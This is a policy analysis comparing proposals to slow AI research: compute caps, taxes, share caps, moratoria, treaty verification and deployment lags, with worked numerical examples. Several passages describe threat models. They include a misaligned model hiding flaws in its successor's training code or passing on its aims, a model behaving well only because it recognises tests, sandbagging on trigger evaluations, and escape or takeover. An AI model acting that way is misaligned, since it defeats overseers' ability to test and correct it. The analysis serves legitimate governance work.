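Suppose that the developer with a million chips loses half its customers, which leaves 200,000 chips to spare. Under an installed-compute cap of a million chips, it could move them all to research, which would raise its R&D compute by a third. A usage cap would hold its research compute steady, so the developer would have to leave the spare chips idle, give them up or rent them out, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1. But as long as it kept the chips, it would have the means to break the cap and a strong commercial reason to do so, because a better model is the most likely way to win customers back.

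In all three cases, a usage cap comes closer to what a regulator wants to limit. An installed-compute cap is more useful for limiting how much research a developer could do if it broke the usage cap.

### Calero's layered limits

Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) centers its proposal on a usage cap. Calero is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable, but wants governments to have the right tools ready if it is.

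The proposal starts with a hard cap on the total R&D compute that each company may use in a year. Calero would count FLOP across all activities, including failed runs, because spending and chip-hours either are easier to manipulate or affect companies unevenly. Compute counts if the company controls it and the outputs benefit R&D in some way. Money spent on using another company's models also counts if the outputs benefit R&D. The cap would therefore cover compute used to generate synthetic training data or run research agents, but presumably not compute for a model that helps the finance department.

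A yearly allowance lets a developer concentrate its research compute in a short period. The developer in the example could put all one million of its chips on research and use up its 1.58 billion chip-hours in about 66 days. If it did this in November and December and started on the next year's allowance in January, it could do more than four months of research at full speed before reaching the cap. A monthly allowance would largely prevent this.

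Below the cap, Calero adds a progressive tax on R&D compute, which starts only above a threshold so that small developers pay nothing. Calero gives no rates, but an invented schedule shows how the tax could work. At $2 per chip-hour and 25 per cent utilisation, 10^27 FLOP cost about $2.2 billion. Suppose the first 10^27 FLOP are untaxed, and the rate on each further unit rises linearly from zero to 100 per cent at a hard cap of 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A company using 3 × 10^27 FLOP would pay a 50 per cent tax on its last unit, and $1.1 billion in total tax on $6.6 billion of compute. A company at the cap would pay $4.4 billion in tax on $11 billion of compute.

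Calero's backstop is a separate cap on the compute used in any single training run. Without it, a company could put its whole yearly allowance into one run and benefit immediately, before limits on research had time to slow progress. The backstop also makes cheating harder, because a huge training run is more difficult to pass off as customer service than thousands of small experiments are.

Finally, a company could earn a higher R&D cap by winning approval for a safety case, a structured argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress. Safety research would then increase the compute a company could use for other research, giving it a reason to do more safety research than the market rewards. But a company under pressure to grow might treat the safety case as a formality, so the value of this provision depends almost entirely on how strict the reviewers are.

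Calero would adjust all these limits as evidence came in. A slowly rising cap would also build up less overhang, or unused potential, than a complete pause.

### When a tax suits the harm better

A cap fixes the amount of research compute but leaves its cost to companies uncertain, while a tax does the reverse. Calero argues that the choice should depend on how harm grows with compute. If harm jumps suddenly, as it might when a model becomes able to escape control, a cap is safer because a tax set too low could let compute pass the danger point. If harm grows smoothly, as when society has a little less time to adapt to each advance, a small overshoot does little damage, and a tax lets companies continue the most valuable research and drop the rest.

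For automated AI research, this advantage could become a drawback. Calero concedes that a tax works badly if the companies willing to pay the most are also doing the riskiest work, and gives software feedback loops as a possible example. There is some reason to expect this. A company that already gives up revenue so that its staff can use its models, as Anthropic does, might pay a research tax, particularly if it expected the research to make its next model much better. Willingness to pay would also rise as agents improved, so a fixed tax would slow research less each year. Calero counts this partly as a benefit, because it releases some of the pressure that would build up under a fixed cap. But in a software intelligence explosion, that release would come at the worst time, which is a good reason to keep the hard cap above the tax.

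Calero considers tradable compute allowances, like those governments use for carbon emissions, but finds them a poor fit. A FLOP used for research is more dangerous at a leading laboratory than at a start-up, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from.

A company could get around any per-company limit by splitting into several companies, each with its own allowance, and a progressive tax makes splitting even more attractive. Under the invented schedule, a company using 3 × 10^27 FLOP could divide itself into three equal parts that each used 10^27 and paid no tax, saving $1.1 billion a year. Calero proposes preventing splits or adding up the compute of related entities, much as the American state laws already do with affiliates' revenue. That should catch subsidiaries, but it is harder to apply to a nominally independent contractor that runs experiments and sells the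 results. A regulator could count the contractor's compute towards its customer's allowance, but would then have to trace purchases as well as ownership.

Honest companies also learn from each other without a contract, through published research and other spillovers. Calero notes that these might keep the whole field advancing even if every company obeyed its cap, in which case governments would need a cap for the field as well. Caps on individual companies constrain only the leaders, so the companies behind them could catch up.

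### Stopping new data centres

Other proposals act on hardware and affect research only indirectly. A data-centre moratorium would stop the construction of new sites, capping a whole country's installed compute. Calero objects that it would affect customers as much as research. It would slow the spread of less capable AI and hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and carries little risk.

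A moratorium would have a weak effect on research compute at first, because existing chips would keep running and developers could give more of them to R&D. Leading developers could also take chips from other users. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent. If the world's total stopped growing, a company with an eighth of it could quadruple its share to half by outbidding others. A moratorium might therefore reduce the compute available to ordinary users of AI well before it slowed the companies doing the most automated research.

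### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Owners of large data centres could keep their chips and leave them in place. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory, and its executive council could limit how many the world produces each year.

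The draft sets no limit on how many declared chips a developer may have. It restricts research compute mainly through rules on use. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires inspectors to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Approved runs may use only techniques on an official list, so nobody could test a new method at that scale. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and the 7 × 10^27 FLOP that OpenAI might use in a year for R&D outside final runs would be enough for 700,000 runs of nearly that size. The thresholds alone would therefore allow a great deal of experimenting. To prevent this, the draft relies on a separate legal ban on research towards superintelligence.

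Research agents are a more serious gap in the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than forbidden research by an existing one. In August 2025 they considered this manageable because the models of the time did not seem capable of contributing much. Research agents have since spread, so that judgement is out of date. The draft does let inspectors have chips switched off when they cannot verify how the chips are being used. That would stop the agents, but it would also stop the customer services that the agreement is meant to preserve.

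The draft also allows a shorter breakout time because it leaves existing chips intact. If governments dismantled the chips and chip factories, a country that wanted to build superintelligence might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues think strong verification makes dismantling unnecessary.

### Chips that can only run models

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends a course of action called Plan A. The United States and China would take joint control of new chips and move existing ones to licensed data centres that each side could audit, then together raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the scenario, reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025,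 so about 300,000 would be missing, though no single group would hold them all. *AI 2040* calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Plan A also involves converting chips to inference-only use, so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. One way to do this is to slow the connections between chips. With 2025 algorithms, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so chips with slow connections can run a finished model but can't easily train a large one together. Buteau points out in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the plan depends on proving continuously, and across borders, that a data centre runs only permitted inference and no hidden training.

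A conversion that worked perfectly would stop every experiment that involves training but leave the research agents running. Its effect would therefore depend heavily on whether labour can replace experiments. In the production function used earlier, research stops if ρ is zero or below. But at ρ = 0.5, with equal weights and ten times today's labour, the research rate would fall from 4.33 to 2.5, a loss of 42 per cent. Agents could still improve the programs that surround a model, or prepare training data for use after the restriction ended.

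Slow connections would also stop large runs more reliably than small ones. Serving a large model requires several chips with fast links between them, so a converted data centre would still contain small groups of chips capable of training. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. A million H100s divided into groups of 16 could in principle run 62,500 experiments of that size at once, so inspectors would need to know what each group was doing.

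Plan A lets compute grow and tries to hold back algorithms. In the comments on the forum version of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one contributor would instead severely restrict the supply of compute and let algorithmic research continue on whatever chips remain. Such a limit would leave agents, experiments and products short of compute, and a developer could not escape it by relabelling its jobs. The contributor thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures, but offers no calculation. The estimate looks optimistic if better algorithms keep reducing the compute that each experiment needs.

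## A ceiling on the share of compute for capabilities research

The AI Futures Project's Plan A depends on an agreement with China, but the group has also proposed limits that the United States could impose on its own companies without waiting for one. These limits are share caps, which are usage caps set as a percentage of total compute.

### Floors in August, a ceiling in November

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, first proposes a stopgap in which the government would require companies to use all their compute for external inference. This would amount to a pause on new models, but developers could stockpile training data beforehand, and their staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

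The next step would let a company resume training if it used at least, for example, 70 per cent of its compute for external inference and 25 per cent for safety research, with the code and results published by default. That leaves at most 5 per cent for capabilities R&D, including training runs, experiments and research agents. Safety research can also make models more capable, and the group counts this spillover as another 5 per cent in its forecast, which makes the effective ceiling about 10 per cent. Companies would also have to stop training on customers' data and buying AI-generated data. Otherwise an outside firm could use a developer's external inference to produce training data and sell it back to the developer.

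A floor on external inference works only if customers want enough service to meet it. Serving customers, including free users, accounted for at most about a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so a 70 per cent floor would require the company to at least double that share. If demand fell short, the company would have to cut its prices or give up chips.

The November version limits capabilities R&D directly. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have developers publish verified compute allocation disclosures, regular reports that an independent auditor checks, and then move compute from capabilities R&D to other uses. Any work that makes models more capable counts towards the ceiling, even if it also makes them safer. Their example uses invented figures:

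| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer inference that the developer later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer inference | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| R&D that does little for capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows appear to make up the capabilities total, which falls from 66 to 20 per cent. (The 1 per cent is the difference between that 20 per cent and the 19 per cent for R&D.)

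Idle chips count towards the total, so a developer could raise its research allowance by buying cheap old chips and leaving them switched off, unless the regulator excluded idle chips. Under a 20 per cent ceiling, the developer could use one more chip for research for every four it added that served customers or sat idle.

### What happens as the fleet grows

Cutting capabilities R&D from 66 to 20 per cent of a fleet divides its compute by 3.3. But developers keep adding chips, and the R&D allowance grows with the fleet:

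months until the old amount returns = 12 × ln(66/20) ÷ ln(yearly growth of the fleet)

If the fleet triples every year, the developer regains its old amount of R&D compute after about 13 months. If the fleet quadruples every year, this takes about 10 months. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending was growing at these rates in November 2026. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that OpenAI's compute stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate the developer would need 18 months. Epoch also expected growth to slow, because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time it takes to plan and build a project.

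The cap still matters after the old amount returns, because without it the developer would have 3.3 times as much. With a fleet that triples yearly, a constant 20 per cent cap keeps R&D compute 13 months behind where it would have been, and the lag never gets longer. To hold research back further, the limit has to tighten as the fleet grows. For a developer that starts with a million H100-equivalents and triples its fleet each year, the rules compare as follows:

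| Rule | R&D compute at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap (66%) | 660,000 | 1,980,000 | 5,940,000 |
| Constant 20% | 200,000 | 600,000 | 1,800,000 |
| 20%, halved each year | 200,000 | 300,000 | 450,000 |
| Absolute cap | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Under the cap that halves each year, R&D compute would return to its old amount after almost three years. To keep R&D compute constant, the regulator would have to lower the cap from 20% to 6.7% after one year and to 2.2% after two.

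An absolute cap like Calero's does this automatically, but the regulator has to choose a number. Using the same number for every company would restrict the largest companies most, while setting a separate number for each would invite lobbying. A single percentage avoids that choice and preserves the companies' ranking, since a developer with twice as many chips would be allowed to do twice as much research.

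### Where the estimate of a year comes from

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They consider this "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or an international agreement like the one MIRI has drafted. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

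The AI Futures Project forecast the effects of its August floors with its AI Futures Model, a simulation of how compute, researchers and software combine to produce more capable AI. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* modifies the model to study a tenfold cut in R&D compute, applied equally to experiments, research agents and final training runs. Takeoff here means the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outclasses the best human experts at nearly everything.

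The model measures capability by effective training compute, E. This is a running total of training FLOP in which each FLOP counts for more if the developer used better software:

yearly increase in E = T × S

T is the number of FLOP the developer puts into training each year, and S is the current efficiency of its software. A new algorithm makes later training more valuable but doesn't change the value of FLOP already spent. After a tenfold cut, the developer still has its best model, but E at first grows only a tenth as fast. Its growth rate then partly recovers, until it matches the rate at which the software improves. The software improves more slowly than before because the developer runs fewer experiments.

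Over the whole takeoff, the slowdown settles at a factor of

N = (R × c^β)^(1/(1+β))

Here c is the factor by which compute falls, R is the factor by which research effort falls as a result, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the Jones model. For example, if c = 10, β = 1 and R = 3.6, takeoff takes six times as long (N = 6). N is larger than R because a developer with smaller training runs needs better software to reach the same capability, and each further improvement is harder to find.

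Across the project's range of assumptions, the median slowdown is sixfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before AI automates coding, the median is about fivefold. Most of the uncertainty comes from the present rate of software progress. The result also depends on how strongly that progress responds to experiment compute, which the project estimated by polling AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess that such a cut would slow progress by 40 per cent, which corresponds to an R of about 1.7 and, if β = 1, an N of about 4. The model may understate the slowdown because it treats all training as one continuous run, whereas developers sometimes have to start over.

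A fall from 66 to 15 per cent is a 4.4-fold cut. If the slowdown follows the same power law for a cut this large, takeoff would take about 3.2 times as long, so an 18-month takeoff would last almost five years. That is far more than a year's delay, but the calculation assumes the developer's compute stays fixed after the cut, whereas a share cap lets it grow.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, includes this growth. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the capability of the current model and is proportional to

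(xK)^ε

where x is the share of compute that goes to capability research and K is the size of the fleet. With ε = 1/2, halving the share cuts the pace to 1/√2, or about 71 per cent. In Gan's scenario the fleet doubles every six months and takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. Gan does not simulate the AI Futures caps, but the equation gives these results when the share starts at 66 per cent:

| Limit on capabilities R&D | Length of takeoff | Delay |
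|---|---|---|
| No cap | 18 months | None |
| 20% | 25 months | 7 months |
| 15% | 27 months | 9 months |
| 10%, the effective ceiling in August | 30 months | 12 months |
| Absolute cap, set at 15% of the starting fleet | 66 months | 48 months |

In this model, a 15 per cent share cap can delay takeoff by at most 13 months, the time the fleet needs to grow 4.4-fold, however long takeoff lasts. The 9-month figure falls to under 7 if ε is 0.3, and rises to 11 if ε is 0.8 or to 12 if the fleet grows only 2.2-fold a year. Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year is therefore plausible, though somewhat high if fleets keep quadrupling every year.

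The delay also depends on when the explosion would have come without the cap. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project's shorter timelines. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the project's forecasts are much too fast, citing internal data from OpenAI and Google which indicate that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. If Naam is right, a cap that starts in January 2027 would restrict research for years before takeoff. By Gan's equation, those extra years would bring the delay closer to 13 months but never beyond it.

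Diminishing returns to compute weaken the cap, but they also mean that a country loses less of its lead by adopting it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability multiplies the compute required, so American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than expected. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, and that domestic pacing could gain "at most a year or so". By that estimate, a 15 per cent cap would use up most of the time available.

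### Months gained early and late

AI Futures Project concedes that capping capabilities research at a constant share of compute adds most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. In its model, a cap slows every stage of takeoff by roughly the same factor, so it adds the most months to the longest stages. The early stages are the longest because research speeds up as models improve. If an early stage took 12 months at full speed and a later one took three, a cap that tripled both would add 24 months to the early stage and only six to the later one.

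Fleet growth makes the imbalance worse. In Gan's model with a 15 per cent cap, the capabilities an uncapped developer would have after six months arrive almost five months late. The next six months' worth of progress adds less than three months to the delay, and the last six months' adds less than two.

The AI Futures Project would prefer to gain time late, when models are more dangerous but can also help more with safety research and governance. But in Gan's account, some of the risk comes from each gain in capability, however slowly the developer makes it, and the rest accumulates month by month because a model in use has repeated opportunities to cause harm. Staying longer at a high level of capability therefore increases exposure to a dangerous model, and is worthwhile only if safety researchers learn enough in the meantime.

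A cap could start loose and tighten later. In Gan's model, a developer that kept its 66 per cent share for twelve months and then dropped to about 5.6 per cent would finish takeoff at the same time as one held to 15 per cent throughout, but all nine months of delay would come in the final stage. The August proposal allows for something similar, because the government would adjust the floors as it measured capabilities, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index. (The project's alternative, a minimum age for models that do AI research, would also shift the delay towards later stages.)

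Waiting to impose a cap also carries risks. Developers might train their models to underperform on the tests that trigger a tighter cap, although the project thinks auditors could probably detect this. The government might change its mind, or models might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that they could automate coding. Companies would also fight a late cap hardest, because it would take effect just when research was most valuable to them. These risks are good reasons to start with a moderate cap, even if its early months are worth less.

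### Limits based on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk itself. Outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's planned work over a coming period would lead to catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require the company to stay below a threshold. In the project's example, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 per cent chance of irreversible AI takeover, which this system might reduce to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that means roughly 1 per cent a month for each. At exactly 1 per cent each, the combined risk would reach 40 per cent after about 17 months, so a longer takeoff would need a lower average. The project admits that even 1 per cent is enormously high by the standards of other industries.

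A risk limit could respond to specific problems. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the company would need to stop using that model, and slowing its research would be a poor substitute. A risk limit would also reward companies for choosing safer but less efficient designs, such as models whose reasoning people can read, because a lower assessed risk would let them continue. A share cap would allow every company the same 15 per cent, regardless of how careful it was.

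The argument for capping shares of compute is that they are harder to manipulate than estimates of risk. When the project wrote its proposal, METR's existing assessments of AI companies did not quantify the risk. Companies would press any assessor to reach a low figure, and a government could use a disputed judgement to punish a company it disliked. An audit finding that a company used 30 per cent of its compute for capabilities R&D under a 15 per cent cap would be much firmer evidence of a violation.

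A ceiling on the share of compute still requires judgement because, as Dean and Larsen acknowledge, capabilities research is hard to define precisely. But the resulting errors are limited. If a company passes off capabilities research using 3 per cent of its compute as safety research, it uses 18 per cent for capabilities instead of 15. A mistaken risk assessment, by contrast, could approve a training run that should not have gone ahead.

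The two approaches can be combined. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes unconditional pacing, such as a 10 per cent cap throughout takeoff, from conditional pacing, which applies only under certain conditions, such as when an assessor finds too much risk. Conditional pacing still needs a limit on compute or some other research input, because a company that fails its assessment has to stop or slow something. Lifland prefers limits that slow research as a whole to limits that only delay training runs, because unused algorithms would accumulate during such a delay and the next approved run could then produce a sudden jump in capabilities. A government could therefore impose a moderate share cap from the start and let risk assessors tighten it, which would move more of the delay to the later stages of takeoff.

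## Limits on which models may do AI research

A share cap lets a developer use its newest model for research as soon as training ends. Other proposals would restrict internal deployment, so the developer's chips would keep running research agents, but weaker ones.

A deployment lag allows only models that finished training at least a certain number of months ago to do AI research. A freeze bars models above a set capability level from doing this research, however old they are. A cap on agents' compute allows any model but limits the number of chips that may run research agents.

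Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model at the start of every January, April, July and October, and runs its research agents on 100,000 chips. Its models' task length, meaning the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks they can usually complete, doubles every four months. The model it finishes on 1 October can handle tasks of 16 hours. If new models keep improving at the same pace, the rules compare as follows:

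| Rule | Best model allowed on 1 October | Its task length | Task length allowed a year later | Chips for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | October | 16 hours | 128 hours | Any number |
| 90-day lag | July | 9.5 hours | 76 hours | Any number |
| Nine-month lag | January | 3.4 hours | 27 hours | Any number |
| Freeze at 10 hours | July | 9.5 hours | At most 10 hours | Any number |
| Cap on agents' compute | October | 16 hours | 128 hours | 30,000 |

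Under a lag, the agents keep improving but stay a fixed time behind the newest model. Under a freeze, they fall further behind every month, although developers can still find ways to run them on less compute. If efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates, the same chips could run four times as many agents after a year.

The same trend would erode a cap on agents' compute. After about ten months, the laboratory could use 30,000 chips to run as many agents as capable as today's as it now runs on 100,000, and move the other 70,000 to experiments. Calero's cap and the AI Futures Project's share caps avoid this problem by counting agents and experiments together.

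### Waits from two weeks to nine months

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested a lag of perhaps nine months as an alternative to its floors on external inference and safety research. It also considered a ban on all use of AI in AI research, and a maximum score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it thought would be more complicated to run. It judged that one country could hold this maximum constant only by setting it fairly high. The project found these limits competitive with its main recommendations but had not evaluated them in as much depth.

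Amodei's essay of 30 November proposed a shorter wait as part of a federal law for frontier companies. He was trying to draw a line within recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. He described a range from ordinary help, such as writing code to filter training data, to models that build their successors without any human intervention or understanding, which he called "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to attempt. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared the wait to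 a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and that it would give people time to study a model before using it to help build the next one.

Anthropic's own wait is much shorter. Amodei wrote that the company "will adopt, as an experiment" a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Anthropic also postponed the internal deployment of one frontier model.

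Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, calculates that 14-day waits would add a total of 84 days if six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from a loss of control, and nothing advances during the waits. On the same assumptions, 90-day waits would add about 18 months and nine-month waits four and a half years. These are upper limits, because people and older agents would keep working. A 14-day wait might add almost nothing, since a careful developer could easily spend two weeks testing a new model before relying on it. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks even the longer legal wait is too weak. Common Dreams (2026) quotes his view that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

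### Weaker agents and slower research

The effect of a lag on agents depends on how fast models are improving. For a steady doubling time, the newest model's task length exceeds that of the best permitted model by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 60 days | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
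| 90 days | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Nine months | 2.2 | 4.8 | 23 |

With a doubling time of four months, a 90-day lag leaves the laboratory with agents that handle tasks about 1.7 times shorter, and a nine-month lag with tasks about 4.8 times shorter. The formula assumes continuous improvement, but models arrive in steps. If a new model arrives every three months, a 14-day lag affects research for only two weeks in each cycle, while a 90-day lag keeps the agents a generation behind almost all the time.

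Research would slow by much less than these factors. A person can divide a 16-hour task into pieces that an older agent can manage, though the work then needs more supervision. The laboratory also keeps its researchers and all its chips, and its experiments take as long as they did before.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes researchers about 9 per cent more productive, which allows a rough estimate of the loss. If the leading score rises by 15 points a year, a nine-month lag is a gap of about 11 points, which would divide the productivity of research labour by about 2.6. In the Cobb-Douglas case, with equal weights on labour and experiments, research would be about 38 per cent slower. A 90-day lag would slow it by about 15 per cent, and a 14-day lag by 2 or 3 per cent.

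Even these figures may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the productivity reports behind the 9 per cent were exaggerated. For comparison, METR's study of Anthropic estimated that the company was advancing at twice its pace up to October 2025, and attributed 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Without that 80 per cent, Anthropic would be advancing at 1.2 times the earlier pace, which is 40 per cent slower than its current one. A nine-month lag should slow research by less than this, because the agents of early 2026 were already better than those of the earlier period. METR's estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a lag imposed in late 2026 would have slowed research moderately at most. The slowdown would grow as agents took over more of the work.

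### Lags compared with compute caps

A lag may have no effect at first, whereas a cut in compute immediately takes chips away from experiments and agents. Anthropic's wait applies to each new model after training, so nothing changes until the company finishes its next one. The AI Futures rule could have an earlier effect, because the laboratory in the example would have to replace its October model with January's on the day the rule began. But if agents still contributed little to research, that change would matter less than losing most of the compute.

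The two kinds of limit also delay different stages of a takeoff. In a hypothetical software intelligence explosion with six rounds, each round produces the model that does the research for the next. The first round takes eight months, and each later round takes half as long as the previous one. One limit is a compute cap that makes every round three times as long, and the other is a three-month wait before the laboratory may use each new model. The example assumes for simplicity that older agents make no progress during the wait.

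| Round | No limit (months) | Compute cap | Three-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| Total | 15.75 | 47.25 | 30.75 |

The compute cap adds more time in total than the wait, but half of that time comes in the first round, when models are weakest. The wait adds nothing to the first round and stretches the last from about a week to more than three months. A new model cannot speed up research until the wait has passed, so each round has a minimum length however fast research becomes, which is not true under a compute cap.

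The AI Futures Project found a similar pattern when it simulated its August proposals. Compared with the compute floors, the nine-month lag allowed faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. The lag also had more effect when takeoff was fast, because a nine-month-old model is then much further behind the newest. The project suggests that the rule could appeal to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, since they would expect the rule to have little effect.

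The minimum length applies only to improvements that require a new model. If the laboratory finds a better program for coordinating its agents, it can run January's model inside that program the same day. A lag could therefore allow a fast loop unless the rule also covered the software around the model. A compute cap would limit that loop too, because the agents need chips to run.

A lag has a clearer advantage in preventing a model from influencing its successor. A misaligned model that does AI research might hide a flaw in the code that trains the next model, or select training data that pass on its aims. Under a compute cap, the laboratory may run fewer copies of its newest model, but those copies can still work on the successor's training from the first day. A lag gives that work to an older, less capable model while people study the newest one.

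This protection lasts only until the wait ends, after which the model may work on its successor unless someone has found a reason to stop it. Ninety days of testing help little if the model behaves well only because it recognises the tests. Amodei's proposed law would therefore add other checks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began using a new frontier model internally, and that regulators could block uses that posed an unacceptable risk.

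### Deciding what counts as AI research

To enforce a lag, someone has to decide which uses of a model contribute to AI research. Writing a new training algorithm clearly does, and drafting an office lease clearly doesn't. But an engineer might use the newest model to repair a database that serves both customers and researchers, or ask it to explain a branch of mathematics and use the answer in an experiment. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify such activity "with some iteration".

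A developer could make auditors' work easier by barring its research teams from using its newest model, because auditors would then need to examine only the exceptions. This would also block some harmless uses, and a researcher could still ask a colleague on a product team to use the model for them.

Training raises a harder problem because reinforcement learning involves running a model in order to improve it. A rule against using any new model to improve AI would prohibit reinforcement learning if read literally. A workable rule would allow a model to take part in its own training but not to design that training, write data for a successor or grade a successor's answers.

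Regulators would also have to decide whether updating a model restarts its waiting period. If every update did, a developer that corrected a dangerous behavior in its permitted model would lose the use of that model for nine months, which would discourage such corrections. If no update did, the developer could use post-training to add new abilities to an old model without waiting. Amodei's condition of "significantly greater capabilities" would exempt minor updates, but a developer could then make a series of small improvements, none of them significant on its own. To prevent that, a regulator could compare each version with the last one that completed the full wait.

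### Exemptions for safety work

Diario TI reports that Amodei's legal wait exempts safety work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a similar exemption for safety and security in Anthropic's 14-day wait. These exemptions make sense because the newest model may be the best at finding security holes or spotting suspicious behaviour in other agents, and because people have to run a new model to learn how dangerous it is.

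But safety research includes deciding how to train the next model to behave well. A misaligned model that did this work under an exemption for safety research could directly shape its successor's values, which a lag is supposed to prevent. The exemption could safely cover testing the new model and fixing the company's security, but not designing the successor's training.

Developers could also describe capabilities research as safety research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. It also offers the option of allowing AI to do safety research only on a reserved share of compute, with the code and results published. Developers would then have less reason to use that compute for capabilities research, because rivals could use the results.

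### Releasing a model before using it for research

Developers usually use a new model for their own research before customers see it. A nine-month lag would probably reverse that order. A developer could not use the new model for research but could sell access to it, so it would have a strong reason to release the model early. The AI Futures Project thinks this would improve society's response to AI, since the public would see what a model can do before it accelerated the developer's research.

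A lag does not guarantee that order, because a developer could wait nine months and then give its research teams a model it still hasn't released. Early release is also risky if criminals could use the model to do serious harm. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and a rule that rewarded early release would discourage such pauses.

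Public access also makes the lag harder to enforce, since a researcher could use the model through an ordinary customer account. Contractors and small AI companies could do this legally if the law covered only frontier developers, as Amodei proposes. The AI Futures rule restricts using a new model for AI research no matter who trained it, so it could stop one American developer from using another's model this way, although it would not bind developers in China.

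ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI. If American developers could only use models at least nine months old for research, and Chinese developers had no such limit, the Chinese developers would be using models two or three months more advanced, though they would still have fewer chips. With a 90-day lag, American developers would keep a lead of three or four months in the models they use for research, so a country acting alone has a reason to choose the shorter lag.

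### Limits on capability itself

A freeze needs a measure of capability that different developers can share. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a measure on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree not to train models beyond a common limit until researchers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring them. This would be broader than a freeze on research agents because it would cover models built for any purpose.

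His proposed measure is based partly on perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The test gives the model a passage that it did not see in training and records the probability that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always assigned a probability of one half to the correct token would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Lower values mean better predictions.

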